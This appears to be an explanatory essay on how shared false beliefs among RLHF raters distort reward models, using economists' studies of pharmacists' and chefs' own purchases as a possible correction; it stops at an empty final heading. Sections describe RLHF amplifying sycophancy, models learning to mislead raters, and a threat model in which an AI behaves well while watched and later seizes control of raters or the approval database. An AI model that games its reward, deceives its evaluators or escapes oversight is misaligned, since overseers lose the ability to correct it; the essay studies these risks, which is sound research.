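# Using Informed People's Own Choices to Correct Preference Data from Misinformed Raters

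## Preference labels, reward models and misinformed raters

Developers train AI systems such as chatbots partly on human judgment. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the one they think is better, and training then makes the system more likely to write answers like the ones they chose. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It works well for qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as tone or clarity. But when the people comparing answers share a false belief, training favours answers that agree with it.

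When people are mistaken about products, what they buy is a poor guide to what serves them. Some economists have therefore used the sophisticated-shopper approach. They look at what well-informed people buy for themselves, such as the painkillers pharmacists choose, and treat those purchases as what similar but less informed people would buy if they knew the same facts. Developers might use this approach to correct the judgments that AI systems train on. The correction needed would depend on how those judgments are used in training and at what point false beliefs affect the process.

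### From comparisons to a trained system

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the procedure into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already answer questions. They then collect people's comparisons of answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those comparisons. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

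A person who makes these comparisons is a rater, and the record of one comparison is a preference label. The rater typically sees two answers side by side and compares them on a scale of, say, five or eight points, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Most developers keep only which answer won and discard the degree of preference. Lambert points out that the winner need not be correct, since both answers can be wrong. He also argues that comparisons work so well because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. That is plausible for poems and summaries but less obvious for medical answers, which can take the same knowledge to judge as to write.

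The reward model is usually a language model too, with a small extra layer that turns a question and an answer into a single number. It stands in for the raters, who could not read every answer the system writes during training. At this stage, the system learns about people's preferences only through that number. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, which accompanies the book, lists what goes into it: helpfulness, honesty, tone, length, the rater's psychology and culture, and how the framing of the comparison influenced the rater. The rater's mistaken beliefs also affect the number.

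### The Bradley–Terry model

Labels record only which answer won. To turn them into scores, developers need an assumption about how people choose, and the standard one goes back to a paper that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Under the Bradley–Terry model each answer has a score r, and the probability that a rater picks B over A depends only on the difference between the two scores:

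P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(B) − r(A))))

The log-odds of choosing B, ln(P / (1 − P)), equal the score gap r(B) − r(A). The probability of choosing B is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when B's score is higher by 1, and 88% when it is higher by 2. During training, an algorithm computes, for each label, the probability that the current scores assign to the answer the rater chose. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. It is 0.31 if the probability is 73% and 1.31 if it is 27%, and the algorithm changes the scores more in the second case.

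Adding five points to every score changes none of these probabilities. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) make the general point in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the data determine the scores only up to an added constant. Statisticians call a quantity identified if the data, under stated assumptions, fit only one value of it. Preference labels identify the gap between two scores but not the scores themselves, since infinitely many pairs of scores fit equally well. This is harmless here because training needs only the gaps.

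Using the formula means assuming that all raters share one score for each answer, but people's tastes differ, and ignoring this makes the results less accurate. In simulations with artificial personas, *The Sign Estimator* (2025) found that standard RLHF disagreed with the population's true preferences 12% of the time, compared with 8% for an estimator designed for differing tastes.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that raters err at random. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) gives the usual reasoning: annotators can make mistakes, so researchers model them as noisily rational, meaning more likely to choose the better option but not certain to. This covers only a narrow class of mistakes. The model is the two-option case of a more general rule, Boltzmann rationality, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that a person could follow that rule perfectly only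 by estimating the value of each option perfectly. The model therefore allows for a rater who clicks the wrong button or wavers between two close answers, but not for one who is sure of something false.

Fitting a reward model would not reveal that a rater was misinformed. Pukdee and colleagues prove that when choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, training with enough data recovers the observed choice probabilities, and that otherwise it recovers the closest match the model allows. Both results concern the choices people made, whatever their reasons. If raters share a false belief that adds a fixed amount to the apparent value of one answer, their choices still follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, but with distorted scores.

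### Two answers to a medical question

In a hypothetical example, someone with a cold asks a chatbot whether antibiotics would help. Answer A is a confident yes, which is wrong. Answer B is correct but hedged: probably not, since viruses cause most colds and antibiotics do not act on viruses, though a doctor may see some other reason to prescribe them.

Suppose people who know the facts value B above A by 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale, so 73% of them choose B. Now suppose the raters believe antibiotics cure colds. A looks right to them and B looks wrong and evasive, so the belief adds 1.6 to A's apparent value. The gap in favour of B becomes 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, and 35% of the raters choose B. The 1.6 is misinformation bias, the part of a person's valuation that comes from false or missing beliefs and does not average out across people.

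Collecting labels from more of these raters does not correct their error. With 100 labels, the share choosing B would fall between about 26% and 45% in 95% of samples. With 10,000 labels, it would fall between 34.5% and 36.4%. As the number of labels grows, the estimate approaches 35%, and a reward model fitted to that share scores A above B by 0.6.

Unlike misinformation, random error averages out as far as the ranking goes, though it can still shrink the measured gap. Suppose the raters know the facts but half of their labels are coin tosses. The share choosing B drops from 73% to 62% and the measured gap from 1 to 0.47, but B stays ahead, and enough labels will show it. Experiments suggest that the harm is limited. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) corrupted training labels at random and measured the accuracy of the resulting reward models on a benchmark where guessing scores about 50%.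 Accuracy was 84.3% with clean labels, 80.4% with a quarter of them random and 75.7% with half of them random.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make the same distinction for another possible cause of error, stress among raters. Errors that average to zero shrink as labels accumulate, but a shift in one direction remains even if every rater works independently. Their figures are also illustrative. Raising the share of raters who prefer an answer from 50% to 53% changes the gap in scores by 0.12, which later training can amplify. They distinguish this shift from correlation between raters, which reduces precision but does not change the average. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, their labels carry about as much information as those of 48 independent people.

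A developer can restore the lost precision by recruiting raters more widely, but this corrects misinformation bias only to the extent that the new raters don't hold the false belief. In the antibiotics example, A still wins most comparisons if more than about 61% of raters hold that belief. If exactly half do, B wins, but by a gap of 0.17, compared with an informed gap of 1.

Preferring a confident wrong answer is a common error in preference data, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which calls it confidence bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on answers that opened with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five preferred wrong answers without the phrase to wrong answers with it. When the correct answer carried the phrase, as in B's situation, their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

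Those results concern reward models, and some of their bias against hedging could have come from something other than the labels. But human choices show the same bias. In the preference datasets that *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. They did not favour emphatic texts over plain ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a much larger effect on belief. People accepted an AI partner's correct statements 87% of the time without a hedge and 49% of the time with one. That figure is based on only 13 turns of a non-medical task.

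In the example, a rater may mark hedging down because they take doubt as a sign of ignorance. That inference is often sensible, but the rater would drop it on learning that B is right, so its effect is part of the bias of 1.6. If the rater simply dislikes reading qualifications, learning this wouldn't change the dislike, and the informed gap of 1 already includes it. The tilt against hedging in the human labels is small compared with 1.6, so most of a bias that large would have to come from belief in the false claim itself.

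### The gap that the labels leave out

The same confusion occurs wherever algorithms learn from behaviour. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues argue in *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) that designers wrongly treat what people do as evidence of what they rationally prefer. They doubt that more data will fix this and suggest, among other things, training algorithms on people who make better decisions, such as safer drivers.

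To follow that suggestion, one has to say what the better deciders are supposed to reveal. For the sophisticated-shopper approach it is informed utility: how good an option is for a person by that person's own standards, once he or she knows the relevant facts. In the example, informed utility favours B by 1. "Own standards" is an important part of the definition. Someone who knows all about antibiotics may still want a short answer, or resent any mention of a doctor, and informed utility counts that. (Whether it is the right thing to aim at is a matter of dispute.)

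The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) poses a closely related problem, which it calls systematic human error. *Cognitive Science*, a page of AISI's research agenda, lists several sources of such error in human judgments, including idiosyncratic priors, limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots. In AISI's setting, a model produces text, code or actions, and one or more raters express preferences about them, with or without stating their confidence. The model has more expertise in the task than the raters or any AI assistants that advise them. AISI also assumes that the outputs have a quality that somebody could in theory know, even if nobody can see it immediately. AISI asks how to align the model, given judges with these limits, so that its outputs are "ultimately good rather than bad".

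The assumption that quality is knowable is easy to accept for the medical fact in the example, since clinical trials can settle whether antibiotics shorten a cold. It is harder to accept for the whole gap of 1, which also depends on how much a hedge annoys people. The assumption about expertise matters more directly for the sophisticated-shopper approach. If the model knows more than everyone alive, there are no informed people to observe, so the approach can only work where some other people know what the raters don't.

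Those other people are experts, meaning people who know the facts that matter to the choice. They can supply two kinds of evidence. The first is an own choice, whose consequences fall on the chooser, as when a doctor with a cold decides whether to take an antibiotic. The second is an expert label, a judgment of an output meant for somebody else, as when a doctor compares A and B for an AI company. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists expert labels among the remedies for fluent wrong answers, and a developer can pay for them. The sophisticated-shopper approach relies on own choices, which are harder to find in this field. Most ordinary preference labels don't qualify, because a paid rater doesn't bear the consequences of the choice. The closest equivalent is a chatbot user's choice between two answers to his or her own question.

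In the example, the misinformed raters' labels determine only the gap of −0.6. An informed gap of 1 with a bias of 1.6 towards A would produce this gap, but so would an informed gap of −0.6 with no bias, in which case A is the better answer for these raters and the reward model is right. The labels fit both cases equally well, so they do not identify informed utility. This is harmful because the two cases call for opposite training, and distinguishing them requires evidence from outside the labels. People who know the facts have no misinformation bias, so if 73% of them chose B, their choices would indicate an informed gap of 1 for them. Whether their choices can also be used to estimate the informed gap for everybody else is an open question.

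## How shared misinformation enters the learned reward

The arithmetic in the antibiotics example, which used one pair of answers, applies to any number of pairs. If raters share false beliefs, the reward model learns the sum of informed utility and misinformation bias, and further training optimizes for that sum.

### What unlimited labels teach the reward model

Let u(y) be the informed utility of an answer y, and b(y) the amount that the raters' false beliefs add to its apparent value. (The amount is negative if the beliefs make the answer look worse.) To a rater, the answer seems to be worth u(y) + b(y). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of a rater choosing y over another answer z are then

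[u(y) + b(y)] − [u(z) + b(z)]

With enough labels, as Pukdee and colleagues proved, the reward model recovers the raters' choice probabilities. This follows from the training penalty. If a share p of raters choose y over z and the model predicts a share q, the average penalty per label is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is smallest when q = p. The model's score gaps therefore equal the raters' log-odds. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove this for a family of choice models that includes Bradley–Terry. Their proof doesn't divide the score into utility and bias, but the definitions of u and b allow that division:

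r(y) = u(y) + b(y) + c

Here c is the constant that comparisons leave undetermined, and only differences in bias matter. If raters wrongly believed that everything a chatbot says about medicine has been checked by a doctor, the belief might raise A and B equally and so cancel out.

The equation is exact only if all raters have the same tastes and beliefs. When half of them believe that antibiotics cure colds, the average bias towards A is half of 1.6, or 0.8, so the equation gives a gap of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 in favour of B. This is close to the fitted gap of 0.17.

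### What further training does with the bias

In the standard formulation, training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(βr(y)), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. β measures how strongly training favours high rewards. Since r includes both informed utility u and bias b, a point of bias promotes an answer as much as a point of informed utility.

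Suppose the starting model writes A and B equally often. Training on the misinformed reward, which scores A 0.6 higher than B, raises the share of A to 65% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 5. An informed reward would lower it to 27% and 0.7%. If the starting model rarely makes the mistake of writing A, the misinformed reward produces fewer mistakes, but this protection weakens as β grows. A share that starts at 1% rises to 1.8% at β = 1 and 17% at β = 5.

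Shapira and colleagues show that, as β increases, the average of any property of the answers changes at a rate equal to the covariance between that property and the reward. For the bias b, this rate is Var(b) + Cov(u, b), computed over the answers the system currently writes. If bias and informed utility u are uncorrelated, the average bias rises. It falls only if more biased answers tend to have such low informed utility that the negative covariance outweighs the variance.

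By the same formula, informed utility changes at the rate Var(u) + Cov(u, b). If u and b are uncorrelated and the standard deviation of bias is half that of utility, light training improves the answers, and a fifth of the gain in reward comes from bias. In the antibiotics example, the false belief raises the reward for the answer that the facts count against. This makes Cov(u, b) negative enough to outweigh Var(u), so training makes the answers worse.

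### Agreement with a user's false claim

Shapira and colleagues apply their covariance result to sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a user's false belief. For example, a user might write, "I think antibiotics will cure my cold." Some of the starting model's possible answers agree with the user and others correct them. The mean reward gap is the average reward of the agreeing answers minus the average reward of the correcting ones. If the gap is positive, light training makes agreement more common.

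Harder training can reverse the effect because it increasingly favours the highest-scoring answers. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and 5% score 3. Agreeing answers then score 0.85 higher on average. If the starting model agrees half the time, agreement rises to 58% at β = 1 but falls to 26% at β = 2.

The mean reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers comes from the raters' labels. When choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the gap equals the average log-odds of raters choosing an agreeing answer over a correcting one. Agreement can win most comparisons and still have a negative gap. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 10% are absurd and win 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are about −0.09. When choices don't follow the model, the average log-odds and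 the fitted reward gap can have opposite signs, unless the raters' average preference is large compared with the fitting error. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with average log-odds of +0.32 and a mean reward gap of −0.07.

A positive gap can arise without misinformation, because a rater may know that the user is wrong and still reward an answer for being supportive. If the rater instead shares the user's belief, the tilt towards agreement includes misinformation bias. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that sycophancy will be worse when users label the answers to their own questions. This would be a problem for the sophisticated-shopper approach, since those labels are the closest thing in chatbot data to own choices. If the conjecture is right, own choices from users who don't know the facts could be worse evidence than ordinary labels.

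Researchers compared the rewards given to answers that agree with a user and answers that correct them. They took factual questions and added either a user's tentative suggestion or a challenge to the system's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. Correcting answers had the higher average score on most prompts, but agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30–40%.

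They also tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. A separate model wrote N answers to each prompt, and they kept the one with the highest reward. As N grew, agreement became more common on prompts with a positive gap and less common on prompts with a negative one. This is good evidence that the reward affects behaviour, but weaker evidence that raters' beliefs affect the reward, since nobody measured what the original raters believed. The agreeing and correcting answers also came from different instructions, and they did not control for length or tone.

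The paper proposes subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false claim, just large enough to keep the rate of agreement at its starting level. It derives the penalty but does not test it. To apply the penalty, a developer would need a reliable way to tell which claims are false, and misinformed raters lack that knowledge.

### Bias that the reward model adds

Real reward models learn from limited data and have to generalise, so they add some error of their own. If we call this error e(y), the learned reward is u(y) + b(y) + e(y), plus the constant.

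Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, came close to measuring e. They made counterfactual pairs, which are two answers that differ mainly in one feature, and tested five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (here a flattering tone rather than agreement with something false). A language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites, instead of a rewrite and the original, helps cancel side effects of rewriting. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority vote with the scores of four reward models.

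The reward models scored the structured answer higher in 89.5% of pairs, and people favoured it about as often. The models diverged more from people on length, scoring the longer answer higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it only 33.7% of the time. Across all five features, the models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, which Bharadwaj and colleagues call the miscalibration rate. For jargon and vagueness, this rate exceeded 50%, so choosing at random would have matched the human majority more often.

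Some of this conflict is probably noise in the human votes. Agreement among the three voters was 72% for length and 74% for sycophancy, on a measure where people tossing coins would average 75%, or somewhat less if they sometimes declared a tie. Agreement was 86% for vagueness, but the researchers cast those votes themselves.

Some of the reward models' bias toward structure and jargon was already in their training labels. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, raters chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one answer was structured, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained it. The bias toward structure comes largely from the people. For jargon, however, people chose the answer containing it only 20.9% of the time in the counterfactual pairs, while the reward models favoured it 47.5% of the time. A plausible explanation is that jargon in the training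 data went along with other qualities that raters liked, and the reward models learned to give credit for the jargon itself.

A developer can find e by comparing the reward model with raters on new pairs, but this comparison can't reveal b. If every rater believes that antibiotics cure colds, a reward model that always agrees with them has a miscalibration rate of zero.

To reduce miscalibration, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, had a language model add it to the losing answer, and trained the reward models further with the original winner still marked as better. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general benchmark for reward models barely changed. Most of the improvement came from jargon and vagueness, the only features whose 95% confidence intervals exclude no change. Miscalibration rose from 12.6%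 to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models had not been favouring those two features more than people did, so the fix overcorrected. The method works only when a developer knows in advance that a feature deserves no credit, so using it against a false belief would require knowing which answers are false.

### Answers that create false beliefs

Raters can hold false beliefs before they read an answer, but the answer itself can also mislead them, and training may make answers more misleading. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, concluding that RLHF had made systems more convincing without making them better at the question-answering and programming tasks tested. People had limited time, for example 3 to 10 minutes, to judge whether an output was correct, and the researchers checked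 these judgments against known answers.

That conclusion now has little experimental support. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and argue that major bugs made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected and reran one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims, though that doesn't establish what the other experiments would show if corrected. According to a comment on the critique, Wen maintains that the setup was realistic, but the commenter disagrees.

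The programming experiment would be weak evidence about misinformed raters even without bugs. According to the full critique, its reward came from passing the two easiest tests for each problem, so it involved no human judgment. In a forum version of the critique, Chandna and colleagues still say it is clearly true, in theory and in deployed systems, that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people.

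### How dangerous biased ratings are

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argues that human raters err in regular, predictable ways, so the best prediction of their ratings includes the errors. He concludes that a system that learns faithfully from the ratings learns a distorted account of what people want, and that perfectly maximising the ratings would kill the raters.

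The 2023 online dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* is about whether errors in human ratings would be catastrophic. One participant expects a somewhat wrong reward model to lose some value where it is wrong, but doesn't see why that would be catastrophic. The other replies that a small error is harmless only if it stays small everywhere, and that ratings are wildly wrong in some situations. Whenever ratings and real benefit differ during training, a system earns more reward by pursuing ratings. Once it has more power, it could do so by forcing raters' fingers onto the approval button or filling the database with approvals.

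The doubter objects that training would penalise such acts, and that a system might learn not to harm people before it understands how ratings work. The reply is that a system which does understand would behave well in a simulated test because the real raters are watching, but would lose that reason once it could control them. The doubter is partly persuaded, but suspects that a system such as GPT-4 works more by overlapping rules of thumb than by planning towards a single goal. This objection is serious because the catastrophic version requires a system that pursues ratings as a goal, and biased labels alone do not establish that a system will do so.

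Commenters on the dialogue argue about an equation of the same form as r = u + b. One, who had proved theorems on the subject with Drake Thomas, points out that extreme selection on utility plus error can still produce unlimited utility. This happens if extreme values are more common for utility than for error, or if the two are independent and extreme values of both are very rare. Another commenter replies that any two functions differ by some "error", and that writing it as a separate term doesn't make it independent of utility. The first concedes that independence is the weakest assumption. It clearly fails in the antibiotics example, where the answer favored by the false belief is worse on the facts.

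Both participants think that raters who knew everything would largely remove the problem, although a system might still learn to pursue ratings for their own sake, since nothing in training would separate ratings from real benefit. No expert knows everything, but correcting the antibiotics answer requires only people who know what antibiotics do and some record of what they choose.

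## What pharmacists and chefs buy for themselves

Economists have a record of informed people's own choices of painkillers. From 2004 to 2011, about 125,000 American households scanned the barcodes of their groceries and medicines for the market research company Nielsen, and some of the shoppers were pharmacists, doctors and nurses. In *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2015) used these records to find out whether people who understand medicines pay extra for famous brands.

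### Why headache remedies suit the question

In 2013 the pharmacy chain CVS sold 100 Bayer aspirin tablets on its website for $6.29 and 100 of its own for $1.99. Bayer is a national brand, and the CVS tablets are a store brand. Both had the same active ingredient, dose and directions. Across all the headache remedies in the study, a store-brand pill cost on average 40% as much as its national-brand equivalent.

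A shopper who buys Bayer anyway may have a good reason. National brands might be made more carefully (in 2006 a company recalled store-brand painkillers because some pills could contain metal fragments), and a familiar name can be comforting in itself. Or the shopper may wrongly believe that Bayer works better. The sales record is the same in both cases, just as a misinformed rater and one who really prefers answer A would give the same labels in the antibiotics example.

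Experts help to tell the two apart. If the national brand were worth three times the price, the people who know most about the pills should buy it too. This inference holds only if the brand is really worth as much to other shoppers as to experts, and only their beliefs about it differ.

The assumption is easier to accept for aspirin than for most products. A chef may choose one breakfast cereal over another because he likes the flavor, but personal taste gives people little reason to prefer one aspirin tablet over another with the same dose. Headache remedies also sell in large enough numbers to study, and many health workers buy them. Pharmacists who buy them are choosing for themselves, since their own households pay for the pills and take them.

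### The purchase records and the surveys

The records give the date, price, product and store chain of each purchase, along with the household's income, education, age, race and location. Bronnenberg and colleagues added two surveys of the same households, in 2008 and 2011, with response rates of 65% and 62%. Both surveys recorded each adult's current or most recent occupation. The 2011 survey also recorded their college major and tested their knowledge of five national brands (Advil, Aleve, Bayer, Excedrin and Tylenol). For each brand they recognised, people picked the active ingredient from six options or said they didn't know.

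The average respondent got 59% of these questions right. Nurses got 85%, pharmacists 89% and physicians 90%. A college degree made much less difference (college graduates got 62%, and people who had not gone beyond high school got 52%). Nurses also knew far more than lawyers, who usually have more schooling and higher pay.

The researchers grouped products that matched on every attribute Nielsen recorded except brand and pack size. Ibuprofen tablets and ibuprofen gelcaps, for example, were in separate groups. They kept a purchase only if panel members had bought both a national brand and a store brand from that group in the same chain and the same quarter, which makes it less likely that a shopper chose Advil because no store brand was available.

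The study is large but includes relatively few experts. In the online appendix, Bronnenberg and colleagues report that the main shopper was a pharmacist in 151 households, a physician in 111 and a chef in 137, compared with a registered nurse in 1,296.

### What pharmacists buy when they have a headache

National brands made up 26% of the headache pills that the average household bought, but only 8.5% of those bought by pharmacists' households. *Informed Shoppers and Brand Premiums* (2014), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, gives a store-brand share of 91% for pharmacists and physicians together, but the paper it summarizes reports that figure for pharmacists alone.

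Even 8.5% may overstate how often pharmacists choose the national brand, because a spouse may have done the shopping or the store brand may have run out. Pharmacists who lived alone bought national brands 5% of the time, and households where both shoppers were pharmacists did so 1.6% of the time. These groups had only 22 and 12 households, but the pattern would fit pharmacists almost never buying the national brand when they have a choice.

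The raw gap of 17 percentage points could still reflect things other than knowledge, such as income or where people shop. Bronnenberg and colleagues therefore estimated a regression of this form:

P(store brand) = α + βK + γX + δZ

K stands for measures of knowledge, such as the quiz score or being a pharmacist. X stands for the household's income and other characteristics, and Z for the place and time of purchase. Each of these adds a fixed amount to the probability of buying the store brand, and β is the amount for knowledge.

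Z contains a separate term for every combination of city or region, store chain and quarter, so the regression compares a pharmacist with other customers of the same chain in the same area and quarter, who faced similar prices and displays. With all the controls included, having a pharmacist or physician as the main shopper raised the probability of buying the store brand by 15 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 9.5 to 21). Other health occupations raised it by 8 points.

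Richer households buy more national brands, so pharmacists' and physicians' high incomes alone should make them more likely to buy Bayer. Controlling for income slightly increases the estimated effect of their expertise. Lawyers have similar incomes and are well educated, but they buy fewer store-brand painkillers than pharmacists, physicians or nurses do.

The result holds across eleven alternative methods, including comparing customers of the same store in the same week, controlling for pack size, and using a logit model, which measures the effect in log-odds rather than as a fixed number of points. The estimate for pharmacists and physicians ranged from 11 to 22 points. The same-store, same-week comparison gave 19 points, but its confidence interval is wide, from about 2 to 36, because the data include so few experts in any one store.

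### Separating knowledge from occupation

Store brands made up just over 60% of purchases by people who could name none of the five ingredients, and nearly 85% of purchases by people who could name all five. After controls, the difference was 19 percentage points. Knowing the ingredients may lead people to buy store brands, but the cause could also run the other way, since people who want to save money may learn the ingredients by reading labels. Reverse causation is less of a concern with occupation, because hardly anyone becomes a pharmacist to save money on medicine.

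Pharmacists' jobs may affect their shopping in other ways, though, such as through staff discounts or free samples. To check this, the researchers looked only at shoppers who were not currently working, and classified them by their last job. The effect of having been a pharmacist or physician was still 14 points. Shoppers in jobs outside health care that require medical knowledge also bought more store brands.

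The link between ingredient knowledge and store-brand purchases is less consistent across college majors. Among graduates, those who had majored in a science outside the health field were 5 points more likely to buy store brands than those with other majors, even after controlling for occupation. They also scored 11 points higher on the ingredient quiz, according to the appendix by Bronnenberg and colleagues. Health majors scored 8 points higher on the quiz but were only 1 point more likely to buy store brands, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

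The most informative check restricts the sample to shoppers who named every ingredient correctly and agreed as strongly as possible that store brands are "just as safe". If pharmacists buy store brands because of what they know and believe, they should behave like other shoppers who know and believe the same. In this sample they nearly did, as the effect of being a pharmacist or physician fell from 15 points to 3, and the effect of other health occupations fell from 8 to 2. Neither remaining effect was statistically significant.

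This is good but not conclusive evidence that expertise works through beliefs. The confidence interval around the 3-point estimate extends to about 10 points. Shoppers in this group already bought store brands 87% of the time, which left little room for pharmacists to buy more. The safety question is also a weaker test of knowledge than the ingredient quiz because, as Bronnenberg and colleagues acknowledge, it has no clearly correct answer. Someone may agree with the statement because they already buy the store brand and are happy with it.

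They also looked for differences in taste. Health workers and other shoppers chose similar mixes of active ingredients and similar proportions of tablets and gelcaps. This makes it more likely that the two groups also have similar preferences for attributes Nielsen doesn't record. The researchers add that any remaining difference probably works against their finding, since physicians should care more than other people about the quality of medicine and so be more willing to pay for a better brand. That argument is reasonable for quality, but it doesn't address the possibility that a familiar name comforts a lay shopper more than it does a pharmacist, which would be a difference in taste rather than a mistake.

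### Salt and sugar

In the second case study, the experts are chefs and the products are pantry staples (salt, sugar and baking soda). Chefs bought store brands 77% of the time, compared with 60% for the average household. After controls, the national-brand share of purchases was 12 percentage points lower for chefs than for similar households without a chef. Other people who work with food, such as cooks and bartenders, differed from similar households by only 2 points. Store-brand staples cost 8% less than national brands on average, so chefs would have given up only a small saving by buying national brands.

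If knowledge explains these results, it should matter mainly in the expert's own field, and for health workers it does. Pharmacists and physicians were no more likely than other people to buy store-brand staples (the estimated difference is 0.2 points, and the data rule out a difference above about 5). People who knew the ingredients of painkillers were no more likely to buy store-brand staples either. This counts against the idea that pharmacists are just thrifty or dislike brands in general.

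Chefs fail the same test, so the evidence that knowledge affects purchases is weaker for them than for pharmacists. They were 11 points more likely than similar shoppers to buy store-brand headache remedies, nearly as large an effect as the 12 points for staples such as salt and sugar. Bronnenberg and colleagues suggest that some of a chef's knowledge carries over to other products, which could happen if years of buying ingredients teach people to distrust brand names. But chefs may also care less about brands for reasons unrelated to their knowledge, in which case the 12 points for staples would overstate the effect of knowledge.

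### Where informed shoppers still buy the brand

The researchers ran the same regressions on every category with enough purchases. Being a pharmacist or physician made buying the store brand more likely in 34 of the 50 health categories (which include headache remedies), and knowing the ingredients of painkillers made it more likely in 43. On average, being a pharmacist or physician cut the probability of buying the national brand by about a quarter.

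The effects of ingredient knowledge were generally larger for medicines than for first aid and eye care. Contact lens solution is the only health product for which the researchers found some professionals recommending national brands because they doubted the quality of store brands. Pharmacists and physicians leaned towards the national brand in 16 categories, but the estimates are too noisy to read much into any one of them. Migraine tablets are one of the 16, even though pharmacists and physicians leaned towards the store brand for all six headache remedies.

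Two other patterns fit the idea that shoppers without expertise overrate brands. Information tended to have a larger effect for products with more advertising. The effect also tended to be larger where the magazine *Consumer Reports* considered store and national brands equivalent, although that difference was not statistically significant.

The results for food and drink are very different. Chefs were more likely than similar shoppers to buy the store brand in 148 categories and less likely in 93, and on average being a chef reduced the probability of buying a national brand by only 2%. Most of the effects for individual categories are too small to distinguish from zero. Sugar, baking mixes and dried fruit had some of the largest effects, while fizzy drinks, yogurt and cereal had some of the smallest.

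Some of the chefs' national-brand purchases seem to reflect a real preference. In the 2013 draft, Bronnenberg and colleagues reported that chefs bought significantly more of the national brand in 16 of the 243 food and drink categories besides pantry staples. Chance alone would produce about six. Researchers who assumed the cheaper product was always just as good would count these purchases as mistakes. Under the sophisticated-shopper approach, the purchases can count as evidence that the brand is worth paying for.

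### A market in which everybody is informed

The table gives estimates by Bronnenberg and colleagues of what would happen if everyone shopped like an expert and prices stayed the same. "Expert" means a pharmacist or physician for health products and a chef for food. Consumer surplus is the value shoppers get from their purchases beyond what they pay. Both changes are percentages of current spending in the category.

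| Products | National-brand share now | Share if everyone were informed | Change in spending | Change in consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headache remedies | 25.8% | 11.7% | −13.5% | +3.8% |
| Other health products | 43.5% | 37.0% | −3.4% | +3.3% |
| Pantry staples | 40.4% | 31.1% | −1.0% | +0.2% |
| Other food and drink | 57.5% | 56.5% | −0.2% | +0.4% |

The changes in share and spending come almost directly from the regressions and the prices, but estimating consumer surplus requires a model of what brands are worth. The researchers assume that an informed shopper values the national brand at a fixed multiple of the value an uninformed shopper places on it. A multiple of 0 means that the brand adds nothing, and a multiple of 1 means that uninformed shoppers already value it correctly. For each category, the researchers choose the multiple that reproduces the gap between experts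 and everybody else.

For headache remedies, the surplus rises by much less than spending falls, because in the model even informed shoppers place some value on the national brand. When they switch to the store brand, they save money but lose that value. The total gain across all these products is only $7.92 a year for the average household.

However, prices would also change. In the model, a single manufacturer sells each national brand and retailers set the prices of their own brands. If shoppers became informed, the manufacturer would cut the price of its headache remedies from 6 times the cost of production to 3.8 times. Consumer surplus would then rise by 15% of spending instead of 4%, and the national brand's share would recover to 28.6%, slightly above where it started. Fully informed shoppers could therefore buy more Bayer than people do now if it were cheap enough, so we can't infer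 what people think a brand is worth from its share of purchases without also knowing its price.

The researchers describe their results on prices and welfare as suggestive illustrations rather than realistic predictions, which seems right given how much the model simplifies. The spending comparison relies on fewer assumptions. If all shoppers in the categories studied had switched to the store brand, they would have spent $44 billion (22%) less a year. The 2013 draft has a similar figure of $32 billion, which Bronnenberg and colleagues compare with a saving of just $1.1 billion if everyone chose as experts do. This evidence suggests that most of what shoppers pay for brands is not the result of misinformation.

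### What the welfare claims leave open

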